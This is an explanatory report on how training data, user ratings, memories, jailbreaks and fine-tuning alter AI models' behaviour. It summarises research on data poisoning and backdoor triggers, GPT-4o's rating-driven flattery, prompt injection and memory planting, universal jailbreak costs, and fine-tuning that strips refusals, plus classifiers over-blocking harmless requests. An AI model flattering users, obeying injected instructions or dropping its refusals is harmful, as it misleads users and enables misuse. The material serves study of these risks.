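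The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that gibberish is simple to teach and that the largest model in these experiments was much smaller than frontier models, so the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier agent steal data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted during pre-training survives realistic post-training. In a related experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

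A bigger difference for hostile raters is that Souly's attacker writes the poisoned documents in full, while a rater has to get the model to write them. The trigger also helps the attacker, because almost nothing in the clean data contains it, so the clean data doesn't contradict what the poisoned documents teach. An invented animal has some of the same advantage, since nobody else asks about it. Thousands of ratings from people who know better would probably contradict a false claim about the stock market.

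Adding clean data can even make poisoning work better. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written the lists for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the tuned model never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists that the model had written for other users, the tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Their explanation is that the first 5,000 lists don't show whether the odd behaviour belongs to Michael or to number lists in general, and the lists for other users show that it belongs to Michael.

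The effect means that a company can't prove a batch of data harmless by training on that batch alone. It doesn't make every small attack dangerous, because it requires a minimum number of poisoned examples, something that distinguishes them, and clean data of the same kind. Unrelated clean data didn't produce it.

The poisoned share of the training data still affects a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned fraction $\epsilon$ grew. The loss of quality followed a power law, approximately $C\epsilon^a$, where $C$ and $a$ varied with the model's size and the stage of training. Making a model worse at everything therefore takes a lot of bad data, though adding one hidden behaviour may take very little.

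Having many more honest users than hostile ones is therefore a poor defence against a narrow attack. But nobody has shown that 200 hostile ratings among a million would work, and the weak results on open questions suggest that they usually wouldn't.

### Flattery without an attacker

The best-documented case of user ratings making a major chatbot worse involved no attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. A week later, the company explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

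The update added a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but found that they can favour agreeable answers. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. The ratings probably contributed to the flattery, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figure for how much. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. People may enjoy a flattering answer at first and later regret having trusted it.

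The obstacle that stops a lone troll didn't apply here, because users had plenty of flattery to upvote. Chatbots often flatter people without being coaxed. Users also didn't need to coordinate, since a mild preference shared by millions of people shifts the model's weights in one direction.

OpenAI tested the update before release and still missed the problem. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this one would probably miss the same problem the training had missed. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. By Sunday 27 April, it could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version,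 which took about 24 hours.

Cursor's argument that real users expose bad behaviour fails in a case like this, because many users had no reason to report the flattery they received.

### Telling helpers from trolls

Meta tried to plan for hostile users. In August 2022 it put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights, on a public website for adults in the United States, to collect their conversations and train later versions on them. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, cite Tay as a warning that some users would be hostile. They planned to train in large, separate batches, so nothing a visitor typed could change the live model's weights.

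Paid reviewers judged 31% of a sample of visitors' messages to be poor, and 42% of those, or about one in eight of all the messages sampled, to be rude or inappropriate. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), Meta's researchers looked for ways to learn from the helpful users and ignore the rest.

In one simulation, a small classifier learned to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels that users supplied. With honest users, it made errors 4% of the time. When half of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the error rate rose to 31%.

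The best filter brought this down to 12%. It divided the data into parts and predicted the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. If a user's labels disagreed with the predictions too often, the filter discarded everything from that user. It then removed individual labels that still looked wrong. Filters that considered each label separately did no better than 19%, because a run of odd labels from the same person is more suspicious than a single one, which could be an honest mistake. When all the users were honest, the best filter only raised errors from 4% to 5%.

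The filters failed against what Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls", who sent only unsafe messages, worded so that their harm was hard to spot, and labelled them all safe. The classifier made errors 21% of the time without a filter, and between 28% and 38% of the time with most of the filters. A filter that learns from users' own labels is likely to fail when half of the users mislabel subtly harmful messages in the same way.

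Someone who follows the method in *LLM Hypnosis* would resemble these trolls in that every upvote supports the same false claim. But a lone attacker would have one account among very many, and 200 near-identical prompts from it should be easy to notice. Spreading the prompts over many accounts would make the attack harder to spot but also more work.

Meta trained a new version of its chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, on data from the public's use of the original on its website. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that the new version beat the original in human evaluations, although problems remained in its conversations.

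### Planted memories and learned rules

An AI product can also change in a lasting way without any change to its weights, for example when an outsider plants a false note in a chatbot's memory. Businesses have started to try this for advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant a favourable memory. The companies put these prompts behind buttons marked "Summarize with AI". Users who clicked got a summary, but the prompt also included a request to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, including some in health and finance and at least one that sold security products.

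Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many succeeded. It found that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviours no longer occurred. The owner of an affected account could delete the memory, but only if they thought to look for it.

Some agents also write their own rules. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from attacks without changing the weights. After each task, a judge model checks whether the agent did something harmful. If so, another model writes a security rule, and the system shows it to the agent in similar tasks later. The main threat is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. On one set of tests, the system cut the share of injections that succeeded from 49% to 0.42%.

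In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (November 2026), Noor and Jiang tried to corrupt this learning with five direct attacks, all of which failed. They couldn't smuggle their own instructions into a rule, bury a good rule under irrelevant ones, or get the system to merge its rules into an unsafe one. Fake evidence of harm didn't fool the judge in any of ten attempts, and the judge also recognised harm that they had split into innocent-looking steps.

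They succeeded by letting the system learn from a real attack, in which a hidden instruction got the agent to add an outsider to a private chat channel. The judge correctly called this harmful, but the resulting rule treated adding anyone to a channel as dangerous. The agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite someone without that episode, but only 18 (36%) after it. In a second batch of runs, it completed 52% after the episode. The agent still blocked every injection, and unrelated tasks were unaffected.

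This worked only on agents that obeyed the hidden instruction. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 ignored it, so the system had nothing to learn from. Noor and Jiang also found that the judge sometimes mistook legitimate actions for harmful ones, so bad rules could arise without an attacker. To address this, they tested each new rule against harmless requests and had the system rewrite any rule that blocked them. This raised the agent's success rate from 52% to 88%. A person can also read and correct the rules, unlike a model's weights, because they are written in plain language.

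### When does a safety test expire?

Safety testers normally examine a fixed model and assume the public will get the same one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that this assumption fails if a model keeps learning from its users. It compares the usual test to a driving test for a car that later modifies its own engine.

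One of its examples is a coding assistant that refuses to help with hacking. Users complain that they are security professionals, and many of them are. If the model is trained on users' satisfaction, it will be rewarded for giving in, because that usually pleases them. After thousands of such exchanges, it may refuse much less than it did in the test, even if nobody has attacked it. The example is hypothetical, but GPT-4o's flattery came about in a similar way.

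Developers can respond by testing every new version, as Cursor does. Each version of Composer stays fixed while people use it, so a test remains valid until the next release. Automated tests fit into a five-hour cycle, but experts who ask a model harder and harder questions to see whether it will help with biological weapons can hardly start again several times a day. According to the essay, if a model also learns from its tests, constant testing could teach it to pass them without making it safer.

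The essay also suggests that developers could limit how far a model may drift from the tested version and test it again when it passes the limit. They could log what the model learns, or keep the parts responsible for safe behaviour separate from the parts that change. Researchers might also learn to check directly that the mechanisms behind refusals are intact, though according to the essay the tools for this don't exist yet. A drift limit would be the easiest to adopt, since DPO already compares the new model's probabilities with the old one's. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance, so a limit could miss a dangerous change in the response to one request and be triggered by a harmless change of tone in every answer.

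The essay also acknowledges that frontier models don't yet learn continuously at scale and probably won't for some time. But outdated tests are already a problem for Composer, and they can be a problem for fixed models too, because a test can be out of date on the day of release if it doesn't cover what the latest training changed. OpenAI released the same fixed version of GPT-4o that it had tested, and the model's flattery reached users because no test checked for it.

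## How far can a prompt alone change what a model does?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards. It works immediately, whereas a user who tries to change the model through ratings has to wait for its maker to train on them. A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, so it affects only the conversation in which it is used. But other people can copy the prompt, and it may work for many of them until the company blocks it.

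A jailbreak can remove nearly all of a model's protection within the conversation. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose work includes attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. The forbidden information its staff got from jailbroken models was about as accurate as if the models had no safeguards. OpenAI found much the same with GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI stopped its other safeguards from blocking anything. The model completed 83.6% of the hacking tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0% with the company's best one. The harm a jailbreak allows depends on what the model could already do.

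### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one request or one kind of request, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biology or hacking. Davies (2025), whose team attacks models for the UK institute, describes universal jailbreaks in *State of Jailbreaks* as recipes for consistently getting accurate, harmful information. Davies contrasts them with the one-off toxic remarks that people coax out of chatbots and post on Twitter.

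Universal jailbreaks matter more than jailbreaks that work on only one request, because serious misuse takes many steps. OpenAI expects that an attacker would need dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model to get meaningful help with hacking. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker would have to work much harder and would get worse results. The company makes a similar argument about biological weapons, where a novice would probably need repeated help with failed steps.

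Most attacks combine several techniques. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) collects 67 techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Some place the harmful request inside, for example, a story or an unfinished document. Others surround it with material that makes compliance look normal or authorised. Some disguise the text so that the model or a safety classifier doesn't recognise it, and others send a prepared follow-up message asking for more detail.

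All of those attacks are static, meaning the attacker writes the messages in advance. In an adaptive attack, a person or program tries a prompt, looks at the model's response, changes the prompt and tries again. This takes more time and money, but it can work on models that resist every ready-made prompt.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK institute measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It tested two models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological weapons. The experts broke the older model in 10 minutes because a publicly known attack worked on it. The newer one required a new attack and took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. They still broke it, as they had every other system the institute had tested.

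The 40-fold figure comes from only two models, and from one of the most heavily defended domains. Davies describes another model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, so results from the best-defended domain alone would make that model look much harder to jailbreak than it is overall. Companies also differ, with some recent models taking about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours.

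The institute found little sign that models become harder to trick as they become more intelligent, as some people had expected. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. A more capable model can be easier to attack, for example if it understands a language that the weaker model monitoring it doesn't. The institute attributes the improvement in models' resistance mainly to companies' spending on safeguards.

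GPT-5.6 Sol has several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers that monitor its internal activity as it writes. These can pause an answer while another check determines whether it is harmful. A separate system scans the conversation, and OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that show a pattern of misuse. None of these layers has to be perfect. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the scanning system caught 95% of the biological material it should have flagged and 81% of the cybersecurity material.

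Hours of expert work are a rough measure of how strong a model's safeguards are, as Davies acknowledges. The experts keep developing better attacks, so a model that takes as long to break as last year's may have stronger safeguards. A novice would probably take far longer. Still, the time needed hasn't become impractical. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking with GPT-5.5, the model before GPT-5.6, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

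### What does a $58 jailbreak cost?

In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI published a different measure, the price of finding a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of their techniques, and 500 that an experienced attacker had put together, on four leading models. The requests were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive weapons, and about hacking. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one of these five domains.

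| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's results for the two weaker models are worse than the prices suggest. Of the combinations the expert chose, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the expert hadn't tailored them to either model.

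The $58 is a simple average, the amount FAR.AI spent on random attacks against Grok divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. This implies a total of about $3,650. But a real attacker needs only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what that person would spend. Their imagined attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the survivors on about 100 requests. With the symbols simplified, the estimate is:

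$$\text{cost}=c\times\big[8+s\,(103-8)\big]\times\frac{N}{W}\times R$$

Here $c$ is the average price of one attempt, and $s$ is the average chance that a combination passes the eight-request screen. The attacker needs 103 requests to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. $N$ is the number of combinations available and $W$ is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker has to try roughly $N/W$ combinations. $R$ raises the cost if the successful combinations are near-copies of one another, because variations on one trick are harder to find by chance than the same number of separate tricks.

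Suppose an attempt costs five cents, 10% of combinations pass the screen, 40 out of 1,000 would pass both tests, and $R$ is 1.5. The attacker then makes an average of 17.5 attempts per combination and tries 25 combinations. With the correction for near-copies, the cost is about $33.

This method gives prices from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for hacking for Grok 4.5, and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skipped the eight-request screen would pay several times more, up to $954 for Grok and $6,200 for Gemini. The order of the models stays the same under all the assumptions Timm and colleagues tried, but the dollar amounts depend on the attacker's method.

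The choice of estimate can even change the order of the domains. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists hacking as Grok's weakest domain, at $24. In the more careful estimate, hacking is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. This could happen if many of the hacking jailbreaks were versions of the same idea.

In biology, the fifth domain, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The expert's combinations had produced ten universal jailbreaks against the earlier Grok 4.3 but produced none against Grok 4.5. The announcement's claim that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested" is therefore too strong. Grok 4.5 was at least as weak as Grok 4.3 in the other domains, which fits the UK institute's view that companies can protect one domain and leave others open.

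### Where the $14,000 comes from

FAR.AI found no combination that worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used a statistical rule to estimate the minimum effort needed to find one. If three in every 1,000 combinations worked, a random search of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time. Having found none, FAR.AI can be 95% confident that the true rate is below three in 1,000, and that someone searching the same way would have to try more than 330 combinations on average to find one that works. It estimates that this would cost at least $14,200.

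This minimum price applies to only one search method. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive attacks, which can work best against the strongest models, so the price for Fable and Sol could be lower for an attacker with a better method.

Other omissions make the prices look too low. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive says they are the cost of API credits, the fees for sending requests to a model. They exclude the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, although people can find many of its ingredients online in a few minutes. The formula also leaves out the risk of getting caught, and an attacker who sends thousands of requests about weapons might well lose the account. Timm and colleagues accept that their figures are better for comparing models than as actual prices.

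The test also covered only chat, not agents. Three automated graders checked whether each answer was specific, relevant and contained the expected kinds of harmful detail. People who checked a sample of 600 answers found that the graders had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2% of the failures as successes, so the totals are more likely too low than too high. But nobody checked whether the answers were correct or would have helped someone build a weapon, so the detailed answers produced by the $58 jailbreak may be wrong.

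FAR.AI argues that attackers refused by one model will try another, so safety depends on the least protected model they can reach. This is convincing when that model is capable enough to help. The UK institute points out that strong safeguards on the most capable models are still useful, because they delay easy access to the newest dangerous abilities and give defenders time to prepare.

### How the UK institute broke GPT-5.6

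FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July and found no universal jailbreak. But OpenAI's system card, published on 9 July, reports that the UK institute had so far found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long agentic tasks, in which the model looked for vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit them. They didn't seem to make the model less skilled.

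The institute had advantages that FAR.AI and ordinary attackers lacked. OpenAI showed it the wording of its safety policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' results in real time. Its experts could see why an attack had failed and adjust it, while FAR.AI sent fixed messages. FAR.AI also ran its tests after the launch, when OpenAI had already worked to fix the specific jailbreaks that the institute reported.

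The two results are therefore compatible. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted a large collection of known tricks, but not a skilled team that could see how its safeguards reacted. Neither test shows how long a skilled outsider who couldn't see those reactions would need to get past the safeguards, which is probably the most important case.

Fixing a known jailbreak seems to work. With the strongest attack from OpenAI's own automated search, the model completed 10% of the hacking tasks while the safeguards were on. After OpenAI responded to the attack, the figure fell to zero. But the institute expected more testing to turn up similar jailbreaks, so each fix may protect only against the attack that prompted it and close variants.

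### Harder targets in autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and put more effort into making the model itself refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how often Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol refused known jailbreaks without the classifiers that normally surround them. On hacking, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol 59%. On high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3% and Sol 5.8%.

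The comparison exaggerates Sol's weakness, because OpenAI used prompts it had designed to break earlier models. Half of them came from an attacking program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the result should reflect more than familiarity with one attacker. Since Sol alone failed so often, much of its success in FAR.AI's test was probably due to the classifiers around it.

OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. Four private teams found no jailbreak that both got past the policies and left the model's skills intact. The card's account of jailbreak testing includes no attempt by the UK institute, so Astra can't be compared directly with GPT-5.6, which failed the institute's tests in every round.

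The extra protection also blocks more harmless requests. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested both models with their safeguards on. Astra refused 83% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66% for Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the safeguards would at first interfere with legitimate work more than the company wanted, including some work with no obvious connection to security.

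### Why did Claude Fable 5 disappear?

In June 2026, one of the world's most capable models was withdrawn for nearly three weeks because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic considers Mythos better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, so it relied on those safeguards to make Fable safe for the public.

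Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US government officials on Thursday evening to report that its researchers had got past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 pm, according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to do so, citing a national security threat without giving details. At about 5:30 pm, the White House sent a letter imposing export controls on both models. By about 10 pm, Fable was no longer available.

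The order barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and working at Anthropic, from using the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

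According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government, Anthropic and outside experts disagreed about how serious this was.

Government officials treated the jailbreak as a threat to national security. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also cites a report that officials suspected a China-linked group of using the same jailbreak. The basis for that suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

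Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow. Anthropic later tested other models, and several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that Amazon had not accessed any of the abilities that distinguish Mythos from other models.

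Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, and she took Anthropic's side. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with their findings. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

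The published evidence favours Anthropic on the jailbreak. A technique gives an attacker very little if it only gets a model to do what freely available models already do. However, most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose. The officials also had learned of a gap in an exceptionally capable model's safeguards two days after its release, and couldn't yet know how far the gap went. That was a reasonable worry, and the later tests don't resolve it. An official told Axios that other models weren't a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. By that reasoning, a small gap in Fable's safeguards could matter more than a large one in a weaker model's. This justified an urgent investigation, but it is harder to see why it justified cutting off every foreign user before anyone had compared Fable's answers with those of other models.

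### The cost of the repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable's users get a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so the new classifier probably did little to keep this information from attackers.

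Fable was already blocking many harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably innocent but resemble harmful ones. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable than for any earlier model. Because of the margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers should produce only answers that are unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic considers Amazon's technique a minor jailbreak of this kind. A narrow harmful jailbreak would give users something specific that the company really wants to block, and a universal one would give them a whole class of such things. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable.

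This defence depends on people accepting that blocking a request in the margin is a precaution. When a company blocks harmless requests and someone gets one through, the safeguard looks broken, whether or not the result endangers anyone.

### How bad is a given jailbreak?

Anthropic said the confusion arose partly because there is no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It is drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four criteria. Amazon's technique shows how they might be applied.

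| Criterion | What earns a high score | What is known about Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It gives users far more than existing tools can | Weaker models found the same vulnerabilities |
| Breadth | It works for many different offensive tasks | It found several vulnerabilities, but Anthropic describes this as routine defensive work |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes little skill or effort to turn into an attack | Anthropic called the technique relatively simple, but Fable wrote exploit code in only one case |
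| Discoverability | People can easily find or obtain it | Moussouris thought the questions were ones defenders normally ask |

Amazon's technique would score low on capability gain, probably low on breadth, and perhaps high on discoverability. Its overall seriousness depends on how much weight each score gets, and Anthropic's proposal has no formula for combining them. Capability gain should probably count most, because if a jailbreak provides nothing new, it makes little difference how many people can find it.

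The Grok 4.5 jailbreaks that FAR.AI found pose the opposite problem. Some worked in several domains, and many of their components were public, so they would score high on breadth and discoverability. But they can't be given the most important score, because FAR.AI didn't measure whether the answers were accurate or went beyond what people could get elsewhere.

Companies also have to hear about a jailbreak before they can score or fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that outside researchers still have no safe and reliable way to report one, even though companies can usually fix it once they know. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which finds jailbreaks for a living, and so has an interest in better treatment for people who report them. When Anthropic brought Fable back, it announced a programme for reporting the model's hacking jailbreaks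 and promised round-the-clock monitoring of its main reporting channels. In September, OpenAI was still working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks.

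## How much fine-tuning does it take to remove refusals?

In 2023, researchers removed most of the refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. In 2026, researchers at Microsoft got a similar result on a range of open-weight models by training each on a single prompt. Unlike a jailbreak, fine-tuning has effects that outlast the conversation.

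### Ten examples against GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with answers that complied. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's paid service, and a downloaded copy of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They then tested each trained model on 330 different requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the companies prohibit, such as fraud and malware. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted those that scored 5, meaning the model had done exactly what the request asked.

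Ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of these fully harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%, and 100 examples raised it to 91.8%. Llama 2's share rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to about 80% with 50, then levelled off. Training on ten examples adjusted Llama 2's weights just five times. Both models kept their general abilities, and the altered versions did slightly better on some ordinary tasks. Training on harmless data also weakened the refusals, though much less.

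The test requests were new to the models, but some may have resembled the training examples. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by leaving illegal activity, hate speech and malware out of the training data and testing the models only on those subjects. Eight open-weight models from five organisations were trained on 100 examples each, which took about an hour on one graphics processor (GPU). Before training, the models gave forbidden answers to between 0% and 25.5% of 200 questions. Afterwards, each did so for at least 98% of them.

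Although the researchers trained a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights only on English examples, it then complied with 98.5% of the harmful questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, up from about 19% in each. Its average score on six tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and other abilities fell only slightly, from 55.8 to 55.1. Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make the model safe, a thousand times as many as Yang and colleagues used to undo that safety training.

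These models were fairly small, but larger ones were vulnerable too. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used one GPU and less than $200 to fine-tune the version of Llama 2-Chat with 70 billion weights. It then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two sets of tests and kept its general abilities.

### Did GPT-4 hold out any better?

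GPT-4 was the most capable model available in late 2023, and OpenAI let outside researchers test whether fine-tuning could remove its safeguards before offering GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) trained it on 340 examples and tested it on 59 other requests that broke OpenAI's rules. The original GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 4 of these requests (6.8%), and the fine-tuned version gave them to 56 (94.9%). The four that the original answered were mild, and included requests for tax advice and for an article promoting gambling.

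GPT-4 still performed better than the weaker model that had written the answers in its training data. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, and its largest drop on any of five tests was three percentage points. The examples seem to have affected GPT-4's refusals much more than its knowledge.

The altered GPT-4 still refused some requests. Zhan and colleagues wrote 16 harder ones, on subjects such as weapons and malware, and it answered ten straight away. It answered the other six only after they coaxed it over several messages, while the original GPT-4 kept refusing. Fine-tuning had therefore removed most refusals and made the rest easy to overcome. This qualifies the other 2023 results, because a model can comply with nearly all of a standard list of harmful requests and still resist unfamiliar ones.

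The researchers put the total cost at under $245. Training made up an estimated $63 of this, and most of the rest went to people who wrote harmful requests. Someone who already had suitable examples would have paid far less.

### From $200 to $2.50

The computing cost of altering open-weight models fell quickly. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in five minutes, for less than 50 cents. The 70-billion-weight version took 45 minutes and less than $2.50. Nine months earlier, Lermen and colleagues had needed a budget of up to $200 for a model of the same size. Newer training methods were another three to five times faster. According to the paper, the job had taken hundreds of GPU hours in 2022 and tens in 2023.

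Most people who want such a model don't even have to train it themselves. The changes fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone can add to their own copy of Llama 3 to remove its safeguards immediately. Only one person has to do the training and share the file, so each other user spends almost nothing, however much the training cost.

### FAR.AI against four companies' models

By 2025, companies that sold fine-tuning had had more than a year to respond to the early experiments. In *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), the nonprofit FAR.AI tested whether they had fixed the problem. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune. They also altered an open-weight Llama model with 70 billion weights, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to imitate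 its R1 model. They didn't fine-tune R1 itself, which has 671 billion weights.

The results were measured with StrongREJECT, a test that scores each answer from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and an answer that complies scores higher the more specific and convincing it is. The four models each averaged no more than 0.06 before fine-tuning and more than 0.8 afterwards, when they rarely refused.

A model can score highly even when altering it has damaged it. One altered version of the DeepSeek model scored over 0.93, but when the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and was answering much worse. They therefore reported a lower-scoring version, after checking that it usually gave detailed answers.

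FAR.AI's full study, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), covered more models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its main experiments used 100 harmful examples per model. Tuning a hosted model cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Tuning GPT-4.1 took less than an hour in all, including ten minutes of an engineer's time.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers used the 100 examples. After training on plain harmful examples, GPT-4o had a StrongREJECT score of only about 0.35. Models scored 0.8 or more when the researchers trained them to be especially susceptible to a particular jailbreak and then used that jailbreak in the test. The strongest ready-made jailbreaks they tried on models without fine-tuning scored below 0.6. GPT-4.1 mini lost some general knowledge during fine-tuning, but three other OpenAI models did not.

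Several newer models were easier to alter than their predecessors. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, was much easier to alter than Gemini 1.5 Flash. So models had become more capable over two years, but their refusals had not become harder to remove.

### What does "a single prompt" mean?

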